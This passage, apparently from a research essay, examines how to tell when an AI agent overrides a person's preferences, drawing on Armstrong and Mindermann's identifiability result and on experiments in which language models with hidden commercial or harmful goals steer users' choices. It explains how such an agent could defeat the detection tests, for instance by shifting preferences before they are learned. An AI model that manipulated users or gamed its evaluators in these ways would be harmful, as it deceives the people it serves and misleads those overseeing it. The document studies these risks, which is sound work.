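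4. If her sensitivity has fallen, find out whether she agreed to this beforehand, and put that agreement through the same three checks. A consent form that she signed at gunpoint doesn't count.
5. Calculate her situation regret and default loss last, to judge how much the agent has cost her. A result of zero on both doesn't excuse an agent that drugged her without her consent.

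## Where the reward and the planner come from: why behaviour alone cannot decide

The regret test needs a reward function and the sensitivity test needs a planner, and so far we have taken both as given. In practice an observer has to work them out from what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that nobody can do this from behaviour alone, however much of it they see.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

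Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can return, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R. For the second part, if p can return π, it does so for at least one reward function, and we can take that one as R.

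The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann admit, but the result is a major problem for learning rewards from behaviour. Suppose a woman has eaten a feast every night of her life. She may want feasts and be good at getting them, or she may want heroin and have a planner that leads her to feast whatever she wants. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the observer already knows her whole policy. Researchers knew of other ambiguities, but an observer can resolve the serious ones by watching somebody who always chooses well in enough different environments. If the person may be making mistakes, the observer can't tell what they want however many environments they are watched in.

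In a compatible pair, the planner only has to return the observed policy for one reward function, R. The observer can choose what the planner returns for all the others, and the sensitivity test compares those outputs. By choosing a suitable pair, an observer can get almost any combination of regret and sensitivity from the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme pairs, which they call degenerate because nobody would accept them as descriptions of a person. The first combines the forced planner with a reward function that gives 0 to everything, so the woman wants nothing and her behaviour serves no goal. The second combines the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. The third reverses both parts of the second, combining a planner that takes the action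 with the lowest immediate reward with a reward function that gives −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.

All three fit any policy. The table applies the two tests to one choice, with enjoyment and pleasure as the candidate rewards.

| Pair | What she wants | Situation regret | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced planner, zero reward | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy planner, reward for doing what she does | To do exactly what she does | 0 | 1 |
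| Both reversed | To do anything else | 1, the highest possible | 1 |

(A footnote in the paper gives the regret of the reversed pair as −1 at each step, but by the paper's own definition it is +1.) These scores are the same whether or not somebody has injected her with heroin. An observer who has accepted one of these pairs therefore learns nothing by comparing her scores before and after the injection, although that comparison helped to tell the tourist from the drugged woman.

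Less extreme pairs can reverse the verdict, such as the pair from the heroin example in which the woman is an opioid-maximiser and sobriety forces her to take the feast.

| Explanation of her behaviour | Regret if the agent injects | Sensitivity if it injects | Regret if it refrains | Sensitivity if it refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants enjoyment, and the injection controls her | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
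| Wants pleasure, and being sober controls her | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Wants whatever the twisted reward favours, and is always rational | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If she wants pleasure, the agent overrides her preferences by withholding the injection. Left alone, she eats a feast worth 1/3 when she could have had heroin worth 1, and both tests flag the agent that left her alone. Default loss would not flag it, because leaving her alone is the default, but it would count the injection as a gain of 2/3.

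An AI that doesn't know which reward is right also can't rule out high regret by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that, whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst regret possible. Reversing a reward shows why. Under R, the AI's regret is the best value minus the value it achieves. Under −R, which turns the worst outcome into the best, its regret is the value it achieves minus the worst value. The two regrets add up to the best value minus the worst, so one of them must be at least half of that difference. If the AI serves the feast, its regret is 0 if she wants enjoyment and 1/2 if she wants the reverse. If it tosses a coin, its regret is 1/4 either way, and it can't guarantee anything lower.

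### Why simple explanations are no safer

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and an observer could try to choose among compatible pairs the same way. A standard measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. Armstrong had hoped this would solve the problem but came to think it doesn't, for the following reasons.

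1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by applying p to R, which takes one short instruction. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
2. Anyone who has a program for the policy can turn it into a degenerate pair with a few more lines, such as "return this policy whatever the reward".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
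4. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, so do their reversed versions, and reversing them costs only two minus signs.
5. The sensible pair, meaning the one that matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is much more complex than the simplest.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first four steps for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which these conversions are short. They need this condition because one could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair and every rival takes millions of characters. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary languages probably qualify, since they can express a minus sign easily.

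The last step is only a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support partly by pointing out how much detail a description of human error contains. In an experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible planner has to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy also doesn't determine which behaviour counts as an error, since people disagree about that. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for several thousand years without finding one.

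A critic replied that the sensible pair could still be the simplest. It may be very complex, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program for that behaviour might work by computing what the person wants and how she goes about getting it. Each degenerate pair would then have to contain that program plus a little more. That small addition could be enough to rule out the degenerate pair, because in the standard version of the rule each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If the sensible pair were 20 bits shorter, it would be about a million times as probable as its rival.

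Armstrong answered with an analogy to two compressed files that unpack to the same picture, one of which also unpacks to a second, complicated picture. That file must be longer unless the second picture follows from the first in some simple way. The shared picture stands for the person's behaviour, and the second stands for the record of her biases, which only the sensible pair of planner and reward contains. The critic thought this assumed what it was meant to prove, since the biases might follow simply from the behaviour. Armstrong accepted that they might, but nobody has found a simple way to derive them. The conjecture seems plausible to me only to that extent, because it rests on a long record of failed attempts and a later one could succeed.

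The reversed pair is a problem even if the critic is right about the others. It makes the same predictions about the woman as the unreversed pair, but an AI that accepted it would try to give her the opposite of what she wants. The critic pointed out that one can add two cancelling minus signs to any scientific theory, and that scientists get by without worrying about it. They can ignore the extra signs because both versions of the theory make the same predictions and nothing else depends on which one they use.

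Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the forced planner with zero reward, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a combination that uses the forced pair in some of the person's situations and the greedy pair in the rest. According to an editor's note to a later repost of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, so it only suggests that the methods machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models would fail too.

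### Assumptions that no observation can supply

People often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation. A *normative assumption* lets an observer choose between reward-planner pairs that fit the same behaviour, and it can't be derived from that behaviour. One example is "She is rational when nobody has injected her". Armstrong treats these assumptions as part of the definition of what a person wants, so an observer can ask whether the definition is sensible but can't check the assumptions against any further fact.

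A commenter on the repost thought a few obvious assumptions would be enough. That morning he had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, and he thought this ruled out any reward function that favoured the stabbing. Armstrong agreed that ruling out a particular bad reward is easy. But he thought that a great many other bad rewards are simpler than the right one, and that an observer who ruled them all out would in effect have specified the right reward by hand. The commenter wondered whether ruling out most of the harmful ones might be good enough.

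It may not be, if an AI acts on whatever remains. Appendix B of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows that an AI can have a reason to override someone even when it considers the twisted reward very improbable, because it gets to choose what the person will pursue afterwards. Suppose it can give the woman a compulsion to hum during dinner. Under the enjoyment reward, humming lowers the value of the feast from 0.5 to 0.49. Under the twisted reward, humming is what she wants once she has the compulsion, and it is worth 1. If the AI gives the twisted reward a probability of 3%, it expects 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.49 ≈ 0.505 from intervening and 0.5 from leaving her alone, so it gives her the compulsion.

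### Choices from before the agent acted

A natural assumption for detecting an override is that what a person did before the agent acted shows what she wants. In the heroin example, this assumption rules out the pleasure reward but not the twisted one. To rule out both, the observer must also assume that the woman's reward doesn't depend on whether the agent intervened. Together, the two assumptions give the verdict most people would expect.

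An agent can defeat the tests by changing a person's preferences before their reward is learned. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people whose reward functions change and AI systems that can influence the change. In one example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Before he has seen any, he never wants to see them, and once he believes them, he always does. An AI that learns his reward while he is still a sceptic, and then holds it fixed, will not show him any. If he is already a believer when it learns his reward, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers, it will lead him to believe them again.

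Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Relearning Bob's reward every year may not prevent it, because once he is a believer he will ask for more of the same. An observer can use choices from an earlier date, but someone who has used the same news feed since she was eleven may have made no adult choices before the agent acted.

### What other people think

An observer could instead accept the account of a person that most people would give. Nearly everyone agrees that paying more for wine because your social security number ends in 97 is a mistake, and that paying more for chocolate because it tastes better isn't. Most people would also say that the injected woman didn't really want the heroin. The enjoyment reward already relies on this kind of judgement.

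Common judgement is less reliable about unusual wants. A man who spends his savings on climbing a dangerous mountain alone may seem irrational to his neighbours, and an observer who deferred to them would assign him high regret for a choice that was entirely his own. People's judgements of their own values can also change with the order of the questions in a survey.

An agent that shifts common judgement doesn't have to act directly on the person whose preferences it overrides. If a tobacco company persuades the public that smokers simply enjoy smoking, it has changed the reward function that an observer would use to judge its products. An AI system that talks to millions of people a day could do this more easily than a tobacco company.

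### Felt and expressed regret

Regret in the everyday sense is another possible source of evidence. Armstrong considers someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. An observer who assumes that expressions of regret are truthful can conclude that she prefers the sword.

Even here, the assumption leaves two possible planners. She may be rational, or she may be an anti-rational person who wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and fails spectacularly at lying. Simplicity can help choose between them now that the assumption has ruled out other planners. Armstrong suggests letting her do something to improve her chances of getting the sword. If she tries to get it and then says she is glad to have it, the explanation that she is rational becomes simpler than its rivals, and repeating the experiment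 with variations strengthens the case.

Armstrong had doubts about this approach. What people say about a present depends on whether they are speaking privately or to the formal relative who gave it to them. An observer would need a detailed account of when expressed regret is genuine. Without one, the observer must again guess which statements express values and which are noise. Armstrong suggests asking people when their regret is genuine, or looking for signs of it in the brain and body. He also warns against relying on regret alone, because the AI might then simply minimise regret.

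Carroll and colleagues describe how that could happen. A woman asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant, trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction, has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly but feeling satisfied, so an observer looking for regret will not see any. The heroin is likewise harder to detect by this test than a drug that does not make the person content.

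### Looking inside: the poker player

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, and how they reach their decisions may reveal the difference. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob (a different Bob from the conspiracy theorist). She has a full house, kings over tens, which beats everything he could hold except the last two tens. But he has been betting very confidently. She could fold, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

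Alice may want the money and call because she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, believe from his confidence that he holds the tens, and call to flatter him by losing. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and her action fits both.

Reading her algorithm could settle the question. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50%. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. The program would show which Alice we are dealing with, provided that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is her estimate of that chance. Human brains have no such labels, so the observer needs assumptions about which brain activity represents what. We could also watch Alice on a night when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that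 interpreting her behaviour that night would already rely on many normative assumptions.

Bob could tamper with this evidence if he knew about it. Suppose an observer decides what Alice wants by checking whether she studies her cards or Bob's face. If Bob pulls his hat down over his eyes, she has only the cards to look at, and she will seem to be playing for money. An agent with access to her brain could mislead the observer in a similar way.

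### Learning a person's biases along with her reward

Systems that learn rewards in practice often assume *noisy rationality*. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the usual formula, in which the probability of choosing option c is proportional to

exp(β × expected value of c)

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At zero her choices are random, and as β grows she picks the best option more often. The formula allows only for random mistakes, so a manipulator can exploit it. Suppose β is 4, and the observer is comparing the enjoyment reward with its mirror image, which assigns 1/2 to heroin and 0 to the feast. Each time the woman takes heroin, the evidence favours the mirror image by a factor of e², or about 7.4. After ten such evenings the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, so an agent that controls ten of her dinners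 can make the observer almost certain of the wrong reward.

Some researchers have tried to learn people's biases together with their rewards, starting from a planner close to noisy rationality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming *resource rationality*, which means that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. They think this may avoid the problem with relying on simplicity. The assumption counts against the reversed pair, since a person who thinks hard and always arrives at the worst option isn't saving effort. It also gives more weight to decisions made after longer thought. An agent could exploit that by giving someone false information and plenty of time to think about it.

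Armstrong and Mindermann had been less hopeful about a related idea, which explains biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. It assumes that people want roughly what evolution favoured, and they clearly don't.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also points out that earlier methods for learning from uncertain or biased people treat a person's policy as fixed over time, although people learn. A commenter on Armstrong's original post had proposed using that learning as evidence. In the commenter's example, a toddler offered a cupcake and a cricket eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time she reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. If we assume that people improve with practice, the change in her choices shows that she prefers the cupcake, although no single choice would show this.

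This assumption is convincing for the toddler, and it doesn't require her to be rational at the start. But a heroin addict's choices also move steadily towards the drug with repetition, and she may smile too. An observer who relied on the assumption would conclude that the addict had gradually discovered how much she likes heroin.

### When the change is a good one

Protecting the reward from every outside influence would go too far, because people often benefit from being changed. Suppose a teacher gets a bored teenager to love mathematics, and by June she is spending her Saturdays on proofs. Those Saturdays have high regret under the reward she had in September but none under her reward in June. As with the taste for opera that a friend encouraged, the form of the change doesn't show whether it was good. Carroll and colleagues can make Bob's conversion seem desirable just by changing the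 story around it, without changing the mathematical model.

They compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's rewards should judge such a change. If the AI judges by the reward Bob has at each moment, it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first exposure at −100 but each later one at +100, so the total is positive from the third exposure onwards. Judging by his final reward gives the AI even more freedom, because his original objection no longer counts.

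Judging the AI by the person's initial reward risks locking in that person's early preferences, and it doesn't reliably prevent change either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, and rates every further step at −10, but the AI goes on encouraging him because his original reward still favours poetry. One could instead use the rewards he would have had if the AI had done nothing, which allows for the ordinary changes of growing up. But that rule gives the AI no credit for improving on what would have happened anyway, as a teacher is meant to do.

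Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter condition, *unambiguous desirability*. Let θ stand for a state of mind the person could reach, with its own reward function, and let EU be the expected total reward over the whole period. Then the AI's policy must satisfy

EU_θ(AI's policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

This resembles Turner's non-obstruction, except that it uses the rewards the person could come to have where Turner uses a set of goals. It protects Bob, because his sceptical self objects to the conspiracy theories, but it also forbids the mathematics lessons, because the teenager in September objects to them. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight rules either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be practical. They remain somewhat optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having settled the theory.

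Asking what the person wanted to become seems more promising. The teenager may have disliked mathematics and still wished she were good at it, while Bob did not want to be a conspiracy theorist. Armstrong notes that people have many preferences about their own future preferences and beliefs, and that they resent a situation much more if someone manipulated them into it. An observer could ask in advance whether a person would welcome both the change and the method.

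However, the answers depend on the wording. The believer who avoids sceptical arguments would probably say no if asked whether he wants to doubt his deity, and yes if asked whether he wants to learn the truth. An agent that words the question itself can often get the answer it needs.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Each of these methods assumes that there is a reward function to find. In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised a similar assumption in behavioural economics. They argued that economists who try to correct people's choices for bias imagine a rational agent inside each person, whose consistent preferences would emerge if the errors were removed. They saw no good psychological grounds for believing in this inner agent. If a diner takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front of the counter, there may be no fact about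 which she really prefers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which don't always produce a ranking. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, without being indifferent between them. The regret test then can't be applied, because it subtracts the value of one option from the value of the other.

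Armstrong describes the planner and the reward as a stance that we adopt towards people to predict them or satisfy their preferences. He doesn't claim that anyone has a planner and a reward in their head. This answers the objection, but it also means that two observers could agree on every fact about a woman and an advertisement, disagree about whether the advertisement overrode her preferences, and have nothing further to investigate.

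A more modest reply is that an observer rarely needs a complete reward function. To show that the agent with the syringe overrode the woman's preferences, the observer only needs to know that she ranks the feast above the heroin. Her reasons and values may well establish that ranking, even if they establish little else. They may not establish a ranking between the cake and the fruit, but in that case it is also doubtful that moving the cake to the front overrides a preference.

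When a person cannot rank her options, the sensitivity test works better if the observer varies her reasons instead of her reward. The woman choosing between two countries may be unable to rank them, but she would presumably reconsider if the democracy cancelled its elections. If she would get on the plane regardless, because somebody had drugged her, the observer could detect that without knowing which country she preferred.

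## Running the tests on people who use AI systems

An experimenter can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding in advance what people will want. In a laboratory market, for example, the experimenter might let one buyer exchange an otherwise worthless token for $5 and another exchange it for $3, and so know what the token is worth to each. Smith (1976) explained the reasoning behind this method, which he called induced value theory, in *Experimental economics*.

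The method suits Armstrong's tests because it lets the experimenter set and vary the reward function. If a coin toss decides which of two rewards each participant has, the two groups should be otherwise similar, so each group's choices show roughly how the other would have chosen had their rewards been swapped.

### A hypothetical experiment

Suppose 400 people choose between two phone plans, H and L, with complicated prices. Half earn a payoff of 1 for picking the cheaper plan for someone who makes a lot of calls (H). The other half earn 1 for picking the cheaper plan for someone who makes few calls (L). In each half, 100 people choose alone, and 100 consult an AI adviser that secretly earns a commission on H. The results in the table are invented, and the ± figures are 95% margins of sampling error.

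| | Choosing alone | With the adviser | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy callers who pick H | 80% | 75% | −5 points |
| Light callers who pick H | 20% | 65% | +45 points |
| Sensitivity | 0.6 ± 0.11 | 0.1 ± 0.13 | −0.5 ± 0.17 |
| Mean regret | 0.2 ± 0.06 | 0.45 ± 0.06 | +0.25 ± 0.08 |

The sensitivity is the difference between the first two rows. Each wrong choice has a regret of 1, so the mean regret is the share of people who pick the wrong plan. With the adviser, 25% of the heavy callers and 65% of the light callers pick the wrong plan, so the mean regret is the average of the two, 0.45.

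The fall in sensitivity is nearly six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear whether the people with the adviser have any sensitivity left. The margin of error for their sensitivity includes zero, and because the measure ignores the sign of the difference, chance alone would produce a sensitivity of about 0.05 on average. The experimenter would need about 325 people with the adviser in each payoff group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true sensitivity of 0.1 from zero.

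The first two rows also help distinguish steering from confusion. An adviser that only confused people would move both groups towards 50%. This one moved the light callers well past 50% and left the heavy callers almost where they were, so it was pushing people towards H. An adviser with no commission might do the same if it were bad at arithmetic. The experimenter could check this by adding groups that consult an adviser without the commission.

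With two options and equal payoffs, the two tests give almost the same information. Mean regret equals (1 − sensitivity)/2 unless the adviser gets people to choose their worse option more often than their better one. With a third option, the tests can disagree. Suppose the third option, M, pays everyone 0.9 and the adviser persuades everyone to choose it. Sensitivity falls to 0, but mean regret is only 0.1, which is lower than when people chose alone.

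Conversations complicate Armstrong's test, which holds the agent's action fixed, because an AI adviser responds differently to different people. Suppose an honest adviser asks people how much they call and recommends the right phone plan to each, and everybody obeys. The sensitivity is 1, although they might have obeyed a wrong recommendation just as readily. To hold the action fixed, the experimenter has to show heavy and light callers the same message. If both groups still obey, the sensitivity is 0, and their good results with the honest adviser depended entirely on its honesty.

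The payoffs rest on the normative assumption that participants want the money. Someone who picks H because she liked the adviser or wants to go home will count as regretting her choice, even if she got what she wanted. The payments also stay the same whatever the adviser does. If it persuades a light caller to care about the environment, and she picks H because it comes from a greener company, the experiment still records a mistake. The design can therefore detect an AI that leads people to choose against their wants, but not one that gives them new wants, like the AI that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

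Known payoffs also aren't enough unless they vary between people. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment with one box that held a guaranteed $1 and another that held either $3 or nothing. Half of the 200 participants faced an AI predictor and half a random wheel. An observer can calculate what each choice was worth, but can't tell from the choices what anyone would have done with different payoffs, because everyone had the same ones.

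### The closest real experiment

None of the studies reviewed here has run the sensitivity test as Armstrong described it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. They assigned participants a set of values, such as liking AI safety, disliking fast development and not minding about public trust. Each participant chose one of three policy proposals and earned $1 for picking the best one by those values. A persuader, either another person or OpenAI's model o3, tried to change the participant's mind in a text conversation.

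The game gives her only five of nine relevant facts. Proposal C looks best to her on those facts, but she would choose B if she knew all nine. The persuader wants A, and can make it look best by revealing two particular facts and withholding the others. If she ends up with A, she has regret compared with an ideal planner that knows everything, but she may have none compared with one that knows only what she knows.

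When o3 had to work out people's values and knowledge on its own, it got them to choose its proposal in 51% of games, compared with 34% for human persuaders. When it could see both, it succeeded in 66%, compared with 35% for the humans. Only the second difference was statistically significant.

These successes look more like persuasion than override. Moore and colleagues worked out what a program that followed the person's assigned values perfectly would have chosen after each conversation. In 61% of games the person chose the same proposal as the program, in 20% she chose a different one that was equally good on the facts revealed, and in 19% she did better. The program never did better than she did. Some games had a proposal that suited both sides better than the person's first choice, so following the persuader could leave her better off by her assigned values, though she might still earn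 nothing because the bonus was only for the best choice.

The experiment also shows how much error to expect even without persuasion. Moore and colleagues excluded 182 of 366 completed games because the person's choice didn't fit her assigned values before the conversation began. Only half of the games started with the right choice, and guessing among the three proposals would be right a third of the time. The result would be the same if a quarter of people followed their assigned values and the rest guessed. Excluding these people makes it easier to see what the persuader changed, but a sensitivity test would need to keep them because it has to measure how well choices follow rewards before the agent acts.

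A further experiment used people's real values, which the researchers inferred from a survey. People's first choices fitted these values in only 146 of 370 completed games (39%), an even lower rate than before. The survey may have been a poor measure, or the facts may have been hard to combine, but the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to infer a person's reward function from a questionnaire.

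In the remaining games, o3 persuaded 66% of people overall, though the same conversations would have persuaded the program in only 12%. Moore and colleagues suggest that the persuaders were probably changing how much people cared about each issue. The evidence for this is weak, because the gap for o3 was 54 percentage points here and had already been 49 points when the values were assigned and the persuader had less reason to change them. Part of the gap arises because people often switch when two proposals are equally good, and the program never does.

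The design would need only a small change to become a sensitivity test. The experimenter would reveal the same facts, in the same words, to people with different assigned values, and compare their choices with those of people who saw no message.

### When the researchers choose the right answer

An experiment can approximate the regret test without varying anyone's reward if the researchers decide which option is best. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine being a user who wanted, for example, a fitness tracker within a certain budget or help with a quarrel between friends. Each problem had one option that the researchers considered best and three they considered harmful. In the shopping problems, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one with expensive features the user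 didn't need, and a cheap one with a costly subscription.

Participants rated the options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. A neutral version tried to help. Two manipulative versions secretly scored 100 points for steering the person to one harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the best one. One of these two versions also had a list of psychological tactics.

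In the shopping problems, 61.4% of ratings shifted to a harmful option with the basic manipulative version, 59.6% with the version that also had the list of tactics, and 28.3% with the neutral version. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% for the basic version and 35.8% for the neutral one.) In the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, in the same order. Adding the tactics evidently made little difference to how often ratings shifted, so a hidden goal was enough to shift them.

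We should subtract the neutral version's figure before blaming manipulation, because that figure includes people's own errors and any bad advice from an AI meant to help. That leaves an effect of about 26 to 33 percentage points in the shopping problems, depending on which of the paper's figures we use. Because the comparison is with a helpful AI, it is closer to action regret than to default loss. The neutral version moved 31.7% of shopping ratings to the best option, and the basic manipulative version moved only 5.3%, so part of what the manipulative version's users lost was good advice.

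The case for calling this an override is fairly strong for the shopping problems, because hardly anyone with a fixed budget wants to pay for a tracker that doesn't exist. It is weaker for the emotional ones, where the researchers counted actively dealing with the problem as best and venting as harmful. Someone whose boss has just criticised her may want to vent and be right to do so. The users were also imaginary and the results are ratings, so nobody lost any money.

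A person's ratings can also change while what she wants stays the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied how people compare two stretches of play in a driving game, where the vehicle loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Without changing these rewards, the researchers changed people's stated preferences by showing them calculations such as the regret of each stretch, training them to judge in a certain way or, in some cases, just rewording the question. Likewise, a person may rate a product differently after a conversation with an AI because she is now answering a different question, such as which option has the most features.

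### Letting people put a price on their choice

Another approach is to let participants show whether they wanted what they chose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading AI models.

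After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and let them decide again.

| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books | Change in share keeping the book, after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page lists them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| AI shows them first, describes them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
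| AI tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| AI tries to persuade, with warnings and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| AI tries to persuade and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Since the sponsorship was random, about 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance. The 61.2% figure therefore shows that the models' instructions strongly affected people's choices. This experiment reverses the sensitivity test by varying the agent's goal and measuring how far the person's choice follows it.

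A person's choice can depend on both the agent's goals and her own preferences. With about 1,100 sponsored books, a model could usually find a sponsored thriller for someone who wanted a thriller. Sponsorship would then strongly affect which title she chose but hardly affect the genre. To measure how sensitive people remained to their own tastes, the experimenters would have had to assign the tastes as well.

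Before the explanation, the share of people who kept their book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7%, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion produced genuine conviction. I think the $1 offer is too coarse a measure to show that, because it detects a loss only when the AI steers someone from a book worth more than $1 to her to one worth less. Someone steered from an $8 book to a $2 one would keep either book, and someone steered from a 90-cent book to a 10-cent one would take the dollar in either case.

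The second decision comes closer to measuring regret by the person's own standards, because she now knows what the AI was doing. The 5-point drop amounts to about one in seven of those who had kept their book, but some people may have given up the book out of annoyance while liking it as much as before. The results clearly show persuasion, but suggest an override for a minority at most.

In the transcripts, models that tried to persuade seldom made outright false claims. They more often warned readers about the unsponsored books or described them flatly, and conversations with more of either were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. A reader might therefore have come away with a badly distorted picture of the other books even if she heard nothing false about the one she chose.

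An AI can also distort a choice through its questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this with simulated shoppers, whose preferences the researchers know because they created them. The simulated assistant asks mainly about the sponsored product's strengths. Suppose a shopper cares most about a laptop's battery, but the assistant asks only about the screen. She answers truthfully, and an honest recommender that sees only her answers picks the sponsored laptop because it has the best screen.

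Her result in a sensitivity test would depend on which payoffs the experimenter varied. The recommendation would follow the candidate rewards perfectly if they differed only in the payoff for the screen, but it wouldn't change at all if they differed in the payoff for the battery. An experimenter should therefore vary the payoffs for qualities the AI doesn't ask about. The simulation can't show how often real shoppers would fail to mention the battery themselves, and the paper makes no claim about real consumers. It belongs to an older line of work that includes 2022 simulations by Carroll and others of recommender systems that shift their users' preferences.

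### Measuring change alone

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment reviewed here, nine studies run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants gave an opinion on a question about public policy, finance or health. They then either talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards, both of which favoured one side. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and could commit to acting on it, including with money. The experiment did not determine what any individual really wanted.

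In one version, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour by amounts that varied by topic and country. Akbulut and colleagues call this *persuasive efficacy*, because a change of mind could result from good arguments as well as from manipulation. Counting it as regret would require showing that the new choices were worse for the people who made them, and the researchers note that causing participants real harm would be unethical.

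They also counted how often the model used manipulative techniques, to measure harm in the process rather than the outcome. The count didn't consistently predict how far people changed. Searching transcripts for guilt trips and false urgency may therefore miss conversations that completely changed a person's choice and flag others that had no effect on it.

### Regret in real conversations

Experiments with small payments can't show how often people come to regret following an AI in ordinary life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The team included Anthropic employees. They consider a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.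 The last condition is close to Armstrong's idea of an override.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as when a user hands important personal decisions to Claude. The most common severe type was the potential for a distorted view of reality, found in 0.076% of conversations. To find cases where the harm had happened, another Claude model looked for signs such as expressions of regret. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and later said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

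The classifier found signs of actions that went against users' values in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound, because many people who regret following Claude's advice never go back to tell it. But the true figure could also be lower, since wrongly flagging just one conversation in 5,000 would produce a rate of 0.02% by itself. Over 95% of the classifier's severity ratings were within one level of human ratings, but the scale has only four levels.

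In these cases the user decides what she really wanted, and an AI model interprets her words. Even setting aside the general doubts about felt regret, the study can't distinguish override from the user's own error. Someone who regrets a message to her sister may have let Claude talk her out of what she meant to say, or she may have asked for a harsh message, got one, and changed her mind the next morning. The study has no comparison group of people who wrote their own messages, and many such people have regrets too.

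Users' ratings conflict with their regrets. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of approving ratings than average.

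## What happens when an AI is built to pass the tests

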